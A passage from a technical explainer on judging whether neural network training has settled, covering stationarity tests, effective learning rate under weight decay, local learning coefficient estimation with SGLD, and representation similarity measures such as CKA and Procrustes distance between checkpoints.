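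A single product fluctuates by about 1, which is 200 times the size of the average. After $n$ steps, the average product has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$. This takes about 40,000 steps to fall to 0.005, and the average takes about 160,000 steps to be two standard errors below zero, whereas the transient was over after 490 steps.

The running sum can be even slower. Starting from $\theta=10$, the transient adds about 5,000 to $S$. $S$ then falls by 0.005 per step in the stationary phase, so it takes about a million steps on average to become negative. Resetting $S$ after the transient avoids this delay but leaves a sum that is mostly noise. It has only about a 56% chance of being negative 1,000 steps after the reset.

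Pesme and colleagues proved that this is a general problem, even for quadratic losses with simple noise. When a run has settled at one learning rate and then continues at a fixed fraction of it, the new transient lasts on the order of $1/\eta$ steps. But if the test averages over any number of steps that grows more slowly than $1/\eta^2$, the probability of a negative result tends to one half as $\eta$ shrinks. A program that cuts the learning rate at every negative result will therefore do so too soon. In their least-squares experiment, the learning rate fell close to zero early on and the loss hardly improved afterwards.

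Chee and Toulis found in simulations that the region where $S$ tends to fall closely matches the region where the weights settle. Pflug's idea is sound in that respect, but this tendency to fall is too weak to detect in time. Chee and Toulis also noted that the test can indicate convergence while a run is diverging. This happens in the example when the learning rate is above 2, because each step overshoots and successive gradients have opposite signs.

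### Measuring distance instead

Pesme and colleagues propose measuring how far the weights have moved from $\theta_0$, their position when the learning rate last changed. Their statistic is the slope of the squared distance on a log-log plot:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\log\lVert\theta_n-\theta_0\rVert^2-\log\lVert\theta_{n/q}-\theta_0\rVert^2}{\log n-\log(n/q)}.$$

The test uses $q=1.5$, so each measurement comes 50% later than the one before. The slope is 2 if the weights move steadily in one direction, 1 if they wander at random and 0 once the distance stops growing. A slope below a threshold such as 0.6 indicates a steady state. The signal is much clearer than Pflug's because the distance starts at zero and grows over a wide range.

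They also tried a version of this test on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. Test accuracy stopped rising around epoch 50, but cutting the learning rate at that point led to a lower final accuracy than waiting until epoch 150. The distance from the starting weights kept growing over that period. An automatic rule based on this distance cut the learning rate around epoch 140 and reached about the same final accuracy as the best hand-picked schedule. The experiment covers one network with one group of settings, and the theory behind the rule covers only quadratic losses. Still, it shows that accuracy can plateau long before the optimizer reaches a steady state.

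### Turning at a constant norm

Distance can also level off for a reason unrelated to learning. In a normalized layer, multiplying the weights $W$ by a positive number leaves the function unchanged, so only their direction matters. A step of fixed length turns a short vector more than a long one. For optimizers such as Adam, whose steps depend little on the size of the gradient, the effective learning rate is therefore

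$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert W\rVert}.$$

Since moving along $W$ doesn't change the loss, the gradient is perpendicular to $W$. By Pythagoras' theorem, a perpendicular step of length $u$ increases $\lVert W\rVert^2$ by $u^2$. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ reduces it by about $2\eta\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$. The two effects balance when

$$\frac{u}{\lVert W\rVert} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda},$$

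the value that the previous section gave for AdamW. The norm then stays constant while the direction keeps turning. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) derives this balance for updates that consist mostly of noise, and reports that it also predicts the behaviour of real networks.

In such layers, the loss gradient is perpendicular to the weights and weight decay pulls parallel to them, so the two can't cancel. Ahn and colleagues use this argument to show that a network with these layers and weight decay has no stationary point unless the layers' weights are zero.

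Random turning alone can therefore produce a steady state in the distance test. If the turns are random, the squared distance from a reference checkpoint approaches $2\lVert W\rVert^2$, the value for two perpendicular vectors of equal length. With the AdamW settings of the previous section ($\eta=0.0024$, $\lambda=0.1$), the slope would fall below 0.6 within about 5,000 steps. At that point, the weights could still be improving along a few directions that matter to the loss.

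### Effective learning rate in language models

Transformers aren't exactly invariant to the scale of their weights, so it was unclear how well the effective learning rate would describe their training. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (August 2026) tested this in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, using models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. They gave runs very different learning rates, then adjusted the weight norms so that $\eta/\lVert W\rVert$ matched across runs at every step.

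The loss curves nearly coincided. Across 26 comparisons, the median gap was 0.0025 and every gap was below 0.005. For comparison, in their main configuration, changing only the random seed for the initial weights produced a gap of 0.011, and changing only the seed for the data order produced a gap of 0.016. They also took a run without weight decay and adjusted only its learning rate to match the effective learning rate of a run with weight decay. Its loss stayed within 0.0048 of the other run's on average. This is strong evidence that weight decay affects the loss mainly through the effective learning rate.

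The match depends on the architecture. When Liu and colleagues removed one normalization step from the attention layers and fixed the adjustable scales of the others, the gap rose from 0.0023 to 0.0184. They also caution that equal losses don't imply equal representations or equal performance on other tasks.

Without weight decay, the weight norm grows and the effective learning rate falls, even if the schedule holds $\eta$ constant. The run can then seem to have levelled off at a constant learning rate while its effective rate is still falling. Logging $\eta/\lVert W\rVert$ for each layer shows the decline.

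### What learning-rate decay reveals

In the example with one weight, cutting the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 eventually lowers the average loss tenfold. The weight was already centred on the minimum, and the cut only reduces its scatter. Zhang and colleagues proved a limited version of this for networks with smooth activation functions. If a run has reached a stationary distribution but not a stationary point, the next step at a sufficiently small learning rate lowers the expected loss. The theorem covers only that step, so it doesn't establish where the run ends up.

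Decay can also reveal gains that the run made earlier. Liu and colleagues describe the loss at step $k$ as

$$L_k = L_\infty + A_k + N_k.$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of training would remove, $A_k$ is the loss from what the model has not yet learned, and $N_k$ is the loss added by recent noise. A higher effective learning rate makes $A_k$ fall faster but raises $N_k$. Suppose one run has $A=0.10$ and $N=0.05$, while another has $A=0.06$ and $N=0.12$. The second run has learned more, but its loss is 0.03 higher. If learning-rate decay removes 90% of the noise term from both runs, the second run's loss becomes 0.033 lower than the first's.

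One experiment tested this account on a language model with 135 million weights, trained with and without weight decay. Weight decay kept the effective learning rate higher. When the learning rate fell only during the last 10% of training, the run with weight decay finished with the higher loss. When it fell during the last 30%, that run finished with the lower loss. The formula predicts this reversal, though the experiment used only one small model. A short learning-rate decay can therefore miss a gain from weight decay.

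### Temporary weight decay with a late benefit

A delayed gain can also appear while the learning rate is constant. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (November 2026), Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained a language model with 1.4 billion weights, applying weight decay for the first 44% of training and then turning it off. At that point, the validation loss was 0.26 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) higher than in a run with no weight decay. The run with temporary weight decay caught up at 73% of training and finished 0.0275 nats lower.

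The learning rate stayed constant until 90% of training, so its decay can't explain the crossing. The weight norms offer a better explanation. When weight decay ended, the treated run's norms were only 12% to 16% as large as the other run's, and by the end they were still only 60% to 66% as large. The treated run therefore took larger steps relative to its weights. Those relative steps shrank as the weights grew back, so its effective learning rate fell even while the scheduled rate was constant.

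Arefin and colleagues tested the explanation on a model with 162 million weights. They held the norms fixed and replayed the relative step sizes recorded in the two original runs. Replaying the treated run's step sizes lowered the final loss by 0.022 to 0.023 nats, compared with 0.017 in the original experiment. Most of this gain remained when they used them only for the period after weight decay ended. Using them only for the period with weight decay, followed by ordinary training, lowered the loss by just 0.0003 nats.

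Larger relative steps don't always help. In the same small model, applying weight decay for 10% of training lowered the final loss by 0.018 nats when it came at the start, but raised it by 0.006 nats when it began 60% of the way through. Most configurations ran only once, and early weight decay did not help a 405-million-weight model trained with AdamW, so the size of the effect in other training setups is uncertain. Still, of the two large runs, the one that finished better looked worse at 44% of training, and anyone comparing them at that point would have discarded it.

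### What follows for the computation

If a run has reached a stationary distribution, everything that depends only on its weights has also stopped drifting. Its outputs on the reference inputs, its representations and its circuits may differ from one checkpoint to the next, but their statistics stay the same. Stationarity is hard to establish, because a flat loss or a constant distance is evidence about only one number. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks, for example, the weight norm was still falling while the training loss was almost flat, so logging both would have shown that the networks were not in a steady state.

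Checkpoints can also disagree with each other in a steady state. In the example with one weight, suppose the answer to some input changes when $\theta$ is above 0.05. At a learning rate of 0.01, about 24% of checkpoints give the less common answer. At 0.001, only about 1.3% do. Decaying the learning rate has made the answer more consistent without moving the centre of the distribution. In a real network, decay can also change circuits and make fine-tuning harder, which later sections cover.

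A steady state provides little information about the shape of the loss around the weights, which the local learning coefficient in the next section measures. Whether training is still making hidden gains during a plateau can be tested by taking two checkpoints from it, training copies of both with the same learning-rate decay, and comparing the difference between their results with the noise floor. If the copies from the later checkpoint do better by more than the noise floor, training was still improving the model during the plateau. If they don't, the decay may have been too short to reveal a gain, as it was in the experiment that decayed the learning rate over only the last 10% of training.

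## Measuring the shape of the loss around a checkpoint

Weights can keep changing while the loss stays level, partly because many changes to them, such as the neuron rescaling described in the first section, have little or no effect on the loss. Likewise, if a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the loss. This freedom is called degeneracy. Degeneracy can change during training while the loss stays the same, so measuring it might reveal a reorganization that doesn't show up in the loss curve.

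The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ depends on two weights and is zero whenever either weight is zero. If training moves the weights along the axes from $(0,1)$ to $(0,0)$ and then to $(1,0)$, the loss stays at zero, but its shape around the weights changes. Changing $w_1$ by 0.1 at the start raises the loss to 0.01, while changing $w_2$ by 0.1 at the end raises it to only 0.0001.

### Why second derivatives are not enough

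The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is the usual tool for describing such a shape, and it measures curvature. At $w = 0$, the loss $w^2$ has a second derivative of 2, while $w^4$ has a second derivative of 0, the same as a loss that does not depend on $w$. Yet moving $w$ from 0 to 3 would raise $w^4$ to 81. Curvature can also change while the number of free directions stays the same. The loss $100w^2$ curves 100 times as sharply as $w^2$, but both constrain one weight.

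Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can give the same function, uses volume instead. The relevant quantity is how fast the set of low-loss weights shrinks as the limit on the loss gets stricter. With a limit of 0.0001, the loss $w^2$ allows weights between −0.01 and 0.01, and $w^4$ allows weights between −0.1 and 0.1. If the limit falls by a factor of 10,000, the first range shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. These correspond to powers of 1/2 and 1/4. In general, the volume of weights near a minimum $w^*$ whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum behaves like

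$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1} \quad\text{as } \epsilon\to 0.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and $m$ affects only the slower logarithmic factor. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, each quartic direction adds 1/4, and each direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. A network with $d$ weights has $\lambda=d/2$ if every direction is quadratic, and degeneracy lowers it. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) proposed the coefficient as a measure of a single trained network's complexity. *Patterning* (2026) explains that Bayesian inference gives the most weight to the solution with the lowest coefficient among those with equal loss.

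### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

No one can compute $\lambda$ exactly for a transformer, so researchers estimate it from the average loss of slightly altered copies of the network:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

$L_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, and the average is over weights drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

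The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the second keeps them close to the checkpoint. Without the second term, the average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ for the toy loss $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$, so the estimator gives exactly 1/2 and 1/4. It still gives 1/2 for $100w^2$.

The usual way to draw the weights is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

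1. Start a copy of the network at the checkpoint.
2. Compute the loss and gradient on a random batch.
3. Update the copy by
$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\big[n\beta\nabla L_m(w_t) + \gamma(w_t-w^*)\big] + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\eta_t,$$
where $L_m$ is the batch loss, $\varepsilon$ the step size and $\eta_t$ standard Gaussian noise.
4. After a few hundred or a few thousand steps, average the recorded losses, subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by $n\beta$.
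5. Repeat with several independent chains and average the results.

The theoretically recommended value is $\beta = 1/\log n$, but when $n$ is large, this makes the gradient term so strong that the sampler needs tiny steps and very long chains. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces $n$ with the batch size, which gives $n\beta = 21.7$ for batches of 100. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$ for the Pythia language models, and lowers the step size from $10^{-3}$ for the smallest model to $3\times10^{-6}$ for one with 6.9 billion weights.

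A plot of the loss along each chain helps calibrate these settings. According to *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), the loss should rise above the checkpoint's value and then fluctuate around a stable mean. Large spikes, a curve that never levels off, or chains that settle at different values are grounds for rejecting the settings. Hoogland and colleagues trace the common failures to three causes: a gradient term that is too strong makes the estimate explode, steps that are too small keep it from converging in time, and a $\gamma$ that is too small lets the chain escape to a better solution.

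Sampler settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints, so the calibration has to cover the whole run. The settings must then stay fixed, or a change in the sampler will look like a change in the network. Reusing the same random noise at every checkpoint makes the curve of estimates smoother.

Even a well-behaved chain may give a wrong estimate of the coefficient. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the known convergence guarantees for SGLD rely on assumptions that degenerate losses probably violate. They tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which the true coefficient is known from theory. A version of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight did best. The results are good evidence that sampling can recover real information about the shape of the loss, though linear networks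 are much simpler than transformers.

### Stages in two small transformers

The reason to expect stages comes from Bayesian statistics. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the favoured region of weight space is the one with the lowest value of approximately

$$n L_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n.$$

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient $\lambda$ of 5, and another has a loss of 0.09 and a $\lambda$ of 10. Bayesian inference favors the simpler solution up to about 4,200 examples and the more accurate one beyond that. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests looking for sudden changes in $\lambda$.

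Hoogland and colleagues looked for stage boundaries in a language model with two attention layers and 3 million weights, and in a transformer with about 50,000 weights trained on in-context regression. In the regression task, each sequence contains inputs and outputs of a new linear function, and the network must predict the output for the next input. They smoothed each curve of estimates, computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and marked a boundary where the slope was zero or briefly came close to it.

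| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predicts common pairs of tokens |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Uses token positions, predicts common longer sequences |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, in-context learning appears |
| Language 5 | From 17,000 | Nothing significant found |
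| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the context |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the context |
| Regression 3 and 4 | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, many normalization weights go to zero |
| Regression 5 | From 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

(An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that what followed it then will follow again.)

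The regression model's first two boundaries are clearly visible in the loss, but its later two and the language model's are not. The third and fourth regression stages are the most relevant to a late plateau. In those stages, the network kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on large inputs, and the estimated coefficient dropped sharply. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the vanishing normalization weights explain part of the drop, because they make the output insensitive to many other weights.

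Hessian statistics revealed only one of the four regression boundaries. From about step 20,000 to step 40,000, the coefficient rose while the curvature fell.

The first four language stages appeared in all five random seeds, so they are probably not sampling noise. The match with behaviour is less certain, because Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes after they had found the boundaries, and a search over many measures is likely to find some that change there. Barez and colleagues note that this kind of after-the-fact matching is typical of the evidence so far, and that no one has yet shown that the coefficient can predict a transition in advance. The boundaries also depend on how much one smooths the curve and how close to zero the slope must be to count as a boundary.

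### Coefficients for single components

A change in one attention head may be too small to show in the local learning coefficient of the whole network. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore let the sampler move only one head's weights and held all other weights fixed. They also computed the coefficient on other text, such as code, instead of the training data, to measure how tightly that text constrains the head.

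In a language model of the same design, heads with the same function had similar curves over training. Two induction heads finished with nearly identical coefficients on the training data, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Disabling each head in turn confirmed the difference, with the higher-coefficient head mattering more for patterns with punctuation and special characters.

The same method also revealed a change in the fifth stage, for which Hoogland and colleagues had no explanation. Wang and colleagues measured the heads on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only simple patterns. When measured on this text, the coefficients of the second-layer heads began to fall during the fifth stage. This suggests that those heads were still losing simpler patterns they had learned.

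Later work uses the same sampling to calculate susceptibilities. A head's susceptibility to a token is the covariance, across the sampled weights, between a quantity computed for the head and the loss on the token. Susceptibilities can show which data a head responds to, whereas a coefficient gives only one number per dataset. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calculates them for 780,000 tokens in context, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies them to a reward model with 9 billion weights. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses them to follow a small language model through the same five stages. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the coefficient to reinforcement learning.

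### Larger language models

Urdshals and colleagues found that the estimated coefficient rises smoothly with training in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. The stages seen in small models are therefore not visible, perhaps because many skills develop at once. The measurements stop at step 90,000 of 143,000 because later checkpoints appeared unstable.

Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimates with how far the weights could be compressed. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over a wide range of checkpoints, the number of values needed grew linearly with the estimated coefficient ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). Both quantities rise during training, which makes a high correlation more likely. The estimated coefficients look unrealistic, since they are only in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights. Wang and colleagues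 likewise trust the ranking of their estimates more than the estimates themselves.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a more basic problem when they tested SGLD on Pythia-1B with a bracket-matching task. With standard settings, the sampler typically moved the weights by about three times their usual size, and none of the 48 chains ended at a model that made nearly the same predictions as the original. In at least 21 of 24 conditions the estimate was negative, because the sampler had in effect trained the model on the brackets. When the pull toward the original weights was strong enough to prevent this ($\gamma$ of about 700,000), the loss had almost no influence on the samples. Urdshals and colleagues used an adaptive sampler and ordinary text, so their estimates may not have this problem.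 Still, anyone who estimates a coefficient should also record how far the sampler moved and how much the predictions changed.

When Ji and colleagues kept the samples where predictions stayed nearly the same, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. The estimate then depends only on the curvatures $\mu_i$:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{n\beta\,\mu_i}{n\beta\,\mu_i+\gamma}.$$

Each direction with curvature far above $\gamma/(n\beta)$ adds one half to the estimate, and much flatter directions add almost nothing. At the stricter settings tested, raising $n\beta/\gamma$ tenfold increased the estimate about fourfold, with no sign of levelling off. The number of directions that count as constrained in this model therefore depends on the sampler's settings, and no setting gives a natural final value.

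### Why a flat curve doesn't mean a finished mechanism

Hoogland and colleagues treat a plateau as the border between two stages of training. If they had stopped training the language model at the first plateau, at step 900, they would have missed everything it later learned about longer sequences and context.

Different mechanisms can also have the same coefficient. The two induction heads are one example. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives an exact example in a tiny network that represents six features in two dimensions. Two of the network's solutions have a coefficient of 8.5, but their losses are 0.0618 and 0.0482. A network that moved from one to the other would show no net change in its coefficient.

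Ji and colleagues provide the most direct test. Before measuring any coefficients, they identified 26 of the model's 144 components as the circuit for matching brackets. They then compared changes in each component's estimated coefficient with changes in how much the predictions depended on that component. The median correlation was 0.47 for the other 118 components but only 0.09 for the 26 in the circuit. They suggest that a circuit component grows stronger along directions that the data already constrain, so the number of constrained directions stays the same. This is only one model and one artificial task, but a component's role can grow while its coefficient stays flat, which is the case that matters most here.

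Rescaling the weights leaves the true coefficient unchanged but can change its estimate, because the sampler's noise and pull act on the weights in absolute units. Growth in the weight norm can therefore determine whether the curve of estimates looks flat. For one attention head, Ji and colleagues report half the sum of the curvatures, which is proportional to the estimate when $n\beta/\gamma$ is small. This quantity went from 0.048 to 0.050 over training when measured in fixed units, but from 0.001 to 0.050 when measured relative to the size of the weights at each checkpoint.

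Finally, the definition requires a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint is rarely at one. A large network can reach a steady state while its full gradient is still far from zero. The sampler can then find lower losses nearby, which pushes the estimate down. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by pulling the sampler strongly enough toward the checkpoint, but no theory explains what those estimates measure. Replacing the loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's predictions avoids the problem, since that divergence is zero at the checkpoint and can't go lower. Ji and colleagues do this, as does *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which estimates the volume directly from a few samples.

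### How often one can measure

One estimate for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU, so measuring every 1,000 steps of training would take about 500 GPU-hours. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 GPU-hours for all the checkpoints of their 3-million-weight language model. Using fewer chains reduced this to about 2 TPU-hours for each additional run, but fewer chains make the estimates noisier, and they were already noisy late in training.

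For a large run, estimates at a few widely spaced checkpoints are therefore more realistic than a full curve. Repeating the estimate at one checkpoint with different sampler seeds shows how much of the difference between checkpoints could be sampling noise. Comparing branches of the run that use different data orders shows how much could come from data order. If the difference is larger than both, estimates for single attention heads or separate kinds of text can help locate the change.

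## Comparing representations between checkpoints

A more direct way to look for change is to run the reference inputs through two checkpoints and compare one layer's activations. Let $X$ be the $n \times p$ matrix of the earlier checkpoint's activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let $Y$ be the corresponding matrix for the later checkpoint. Subtracting each column's mean before the comparison removes constant shifts, which a bias in the next layer could cancel.

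Two checkpoints from the same run have the same neurons, so the simplest measure is the raw relative difference, $\lVert X-Y\rVert/\lVert X\rVert$. A tiny difference means that nothing large has changed in the layer, but a large one may still be harmless because the next layer may have adjusted to it, as in the rescaled two-neuron network of the first section. The measures below differ mainly in which changes they treat as harmless.

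### What each measure ignores

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** ignores more differences between representations than the other measures in this section. It finds a weighted sum of $X$'s columns and a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The similarity is the average of these correlations, and multiplying $X$ by any invertible matrix $A$ doesn't change it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains the case for this invariance, which is that the next layer could absorb $A^{-1}$ into its weights and produce the same output.

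Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) has two weaknesses as a way to compare checkpoints. First, its score doesn't change when either representation is transformed by an invertible linear map. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any score with this property is the same for every pair of full-rank representations. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 neurons, CCA would rate almost any two checkpoints as identical. Second, CCA ignores how much the activations vary along each direction. This discards information, since separately trained networks tend to agree on which directions vary most. CCA is suited to testing whether the same information is still linearly available, provided there are far more inputs than neurons.

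*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) reduces the influence of small, noisy directions before applying CCA. It keeps only enough directions to explain 99% of the variance in each representation.

**Linear CKA** ignores only rotations (including reflections and reordered neurons) and uniform scaling:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

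where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Equivalently, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, it is the cosine between two tables that list how similar each pair of inputs is. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the numerator as

$$\sum_{i,j}\lambda^X_i\,\lambda^Y_j\,\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2,$$

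where the $u$ are the principal directions of variation over the inputs and the $\lambda$ their squared lengths. A match between two directions therefore counts in proportion to the product of their squared lengths, so a few large directions can determine the score.

CKA became popular partly because it could match layers across separately trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image network from different starting weights and checked whether each layer's closest match in another copy was the corresponding layer. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, while SVCCA did so 9.9% to 15.1% of the time, depending on how they averaged its correlations. In transformers, all the measures did better than chance. Telling layers apart is much easier than detecting a small late change in one layer, so these results are weak evidence about CKA's sensitivity within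 a run.

**Procrustes distance** ignores the same changes as CKA if both matrices are first scaled to length 1. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what remains:

$$d^2 = \min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F^2 = 2-2s,\qquad s=\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The similarity $s$ weights directions by their squared lengths rather than by products of squared lengths, so small directions count for more than in CKA. That makes it the better single score for late training.

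**Nearest-neighbour overlap** is the average share of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours that stay the same:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Nearest-neighbour overlap between checkpoints does not detect changes that leave each input's neighbours the same, even if whole groups of inputs move a long way. It is useful for comparing fine distinctions between inputs, but not for comparing how the groups are arranged.

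### Replacing a small direction entirely

Suppose a layer represents 200 inputs along two orthogonal directions. The first has a squared length of 100 and splits the inputs into two equal groups. The second has a squared length of 1 and separates the inputs within each group. Further training keeps the first direction and replaces the second with an unrelated one of the same size, orthogonal to both. Linear CKA is then

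$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+1^2}=0.9999.$$

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Value after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Raw relative difference | None | 0.14 (0 means no change) |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 0.5 |
| SVCCA with a 99% cut | The same, plus everything outside the cut | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.9999 |
| Procrustes similarity $s$ | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.990 |
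| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | Anything that keeps the neighbours | About 0.10 |

SVCCA does worst here because the first direction explains 99.01% of the variance, so its truncation step removes the second direction, the only one that changed. The neighbour overlap falls to chance within a group, because only the second direction determined which inputs in a group were close together.

Small directions like this one can matter a lot in language models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo-2-7B correctly answered 97.0% of the questions in SciQ, a multiple-choice science test. Accuracy was still 97.0% after the 50 largest directions were removed from the model's representation. Keeping only those 50 reduced it to 30.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.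 Results were similar for five other models. The directions that weigh most in CKA were thus neither necessary nor sufficient for this task.

*Normalized Space Alignment* (Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh, 2024) tested CKA's sensitivity on an image network by deleting directions from a layer, smallest first. CKA did not detect the change until about 99% of the directions were gone. A change counted as detected only if it exceeded the difference between two separately trained networks, which is a high threshold. A noise floor measured from branches of one run would be lower, but it would not change the weights that CKA gives to large and small directions.

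### One degree at a time

These measures can also miss slow drift, as can the cosine similarity of successive activations. For example, suppose a feature's responses to the reference inputs form a vector that turns by one degree between saved checkpoints. The cosine similarity between successive vectors is 0.99985, and linear CKA, which for a single direction is the squared cosine, is 0.9997. If the vector keeps turning in the same direction, after 90 checkpoints it is orthogonal to the starting vector, and both scores between the two are zero.

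If the turns were in random directions in a high-dimensional space instead, the cosine with the start would still be about $0.99985^{90}\approx 0.986$. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one gives the same result in both cases, so steady drift can be distinguished from random movement only by comparing with a fixed earlier checkpoint.

The fixed checkpoint isn't enough on its own either. Once the feature is orthogonal to its starting direction, it can keep turning into new directions while the score stays at zero. The comparison with the previous checkpoint then shows that it is still moving. A layer has therefore settled only if

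1. its similarity to the previous checkpoint is within the noise floor for that interval, and
2. its similarity to the fixed checkpoint has stopped falling, at a level well above that of unrelated representations.

Shuffling the rows of $Y$ gives the score for unrelated representations. At a constant learning rate, the second score normally levels off below 1 because the weights keep moving even in a steady state.

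Using the last checkpoint as the reference is common but misleading. The turning feature's cosine would climb smoothly from 0 to 1 over the final 90 checkpoints, which looks like convergence even though the feature turns at a constant speed. Raghu and colleagues made this kind of comparison in image networks and found that layers near the input approached their final representations first. The order of the layers is still informative, because every layer's curve has to end at 1. Their finding also led them to propose Freeze Training (covered in a later section), which stops updating the lower layers early.

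### Where CKA fails, and the replies

The ordinary formula for CKA is biased upward when neurons outnumber inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random matrices. If both have $p$ columns, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{p}{p+n+1}.$$

With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, two unrelated matrices would score 0.80, compared with 0.04 for 100,000 inputs. A fall from 1 to 0.95 with 1,000 inputs is therefore a quarter of the way to the score for unrelated matrices, even though it looks negligible on a scale that starts at 0. The bias is usually smaller for a real layer than for random columns because the layer's activations are correlated.

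A debiased version corrects this. Let $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$, set both diagonals to zero, and compute

$$h(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(KL)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top KL\,\mathbf 1}{n-2}\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Debiased CKA is $h(K,L)/\sqrt{h(K,K)\,h(L,L)}$. It is close to zero for unrelated representations and can be slightly negative. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with recordings of human brain activity. Shuffling the recordings, so that they no longer matched the images, hardly changed ordinary CKA, while debiased CKA fell to zero. There is little reason to use the ordinary version when inputs are scarce.

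Debiasing CKA doesn't make it robust to outliers. Murphy and colleagues cite work by Davari and colleagues showing that CKA is sensitive to moving a subset of the points, and that the score can be deliberately raised or lowered without changing what the network does. Moving a few points can be enough to do this. Suppose a layer uses 100 directions with a variance of 1 each, so its activations have a typical length of 10. Now move the activations for 1% of the inputs a distance of 40 along a direction that the layer had not used. CKA between the original and changed activations falls from 1 to 0.53. If the next layer has zero weights on that direction, the network's outputs stay the same.

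The same thing can happen with activity that affects every input. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to train networks to solve a task differently from a reference network, so they penalized similarity to it. They rejected CKA as the similarity measure because a network could lower it by keeping the old solution and adding large, irrelevant activity. If the old solution is one direction with a squared length of 1 and the added activity has a squared length of 100, CKA is 0.01 even though the old solution is intact.

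They used linear prediction instead. For checkpoints, the share of the earlier representation that a linear map can predict from the later one is

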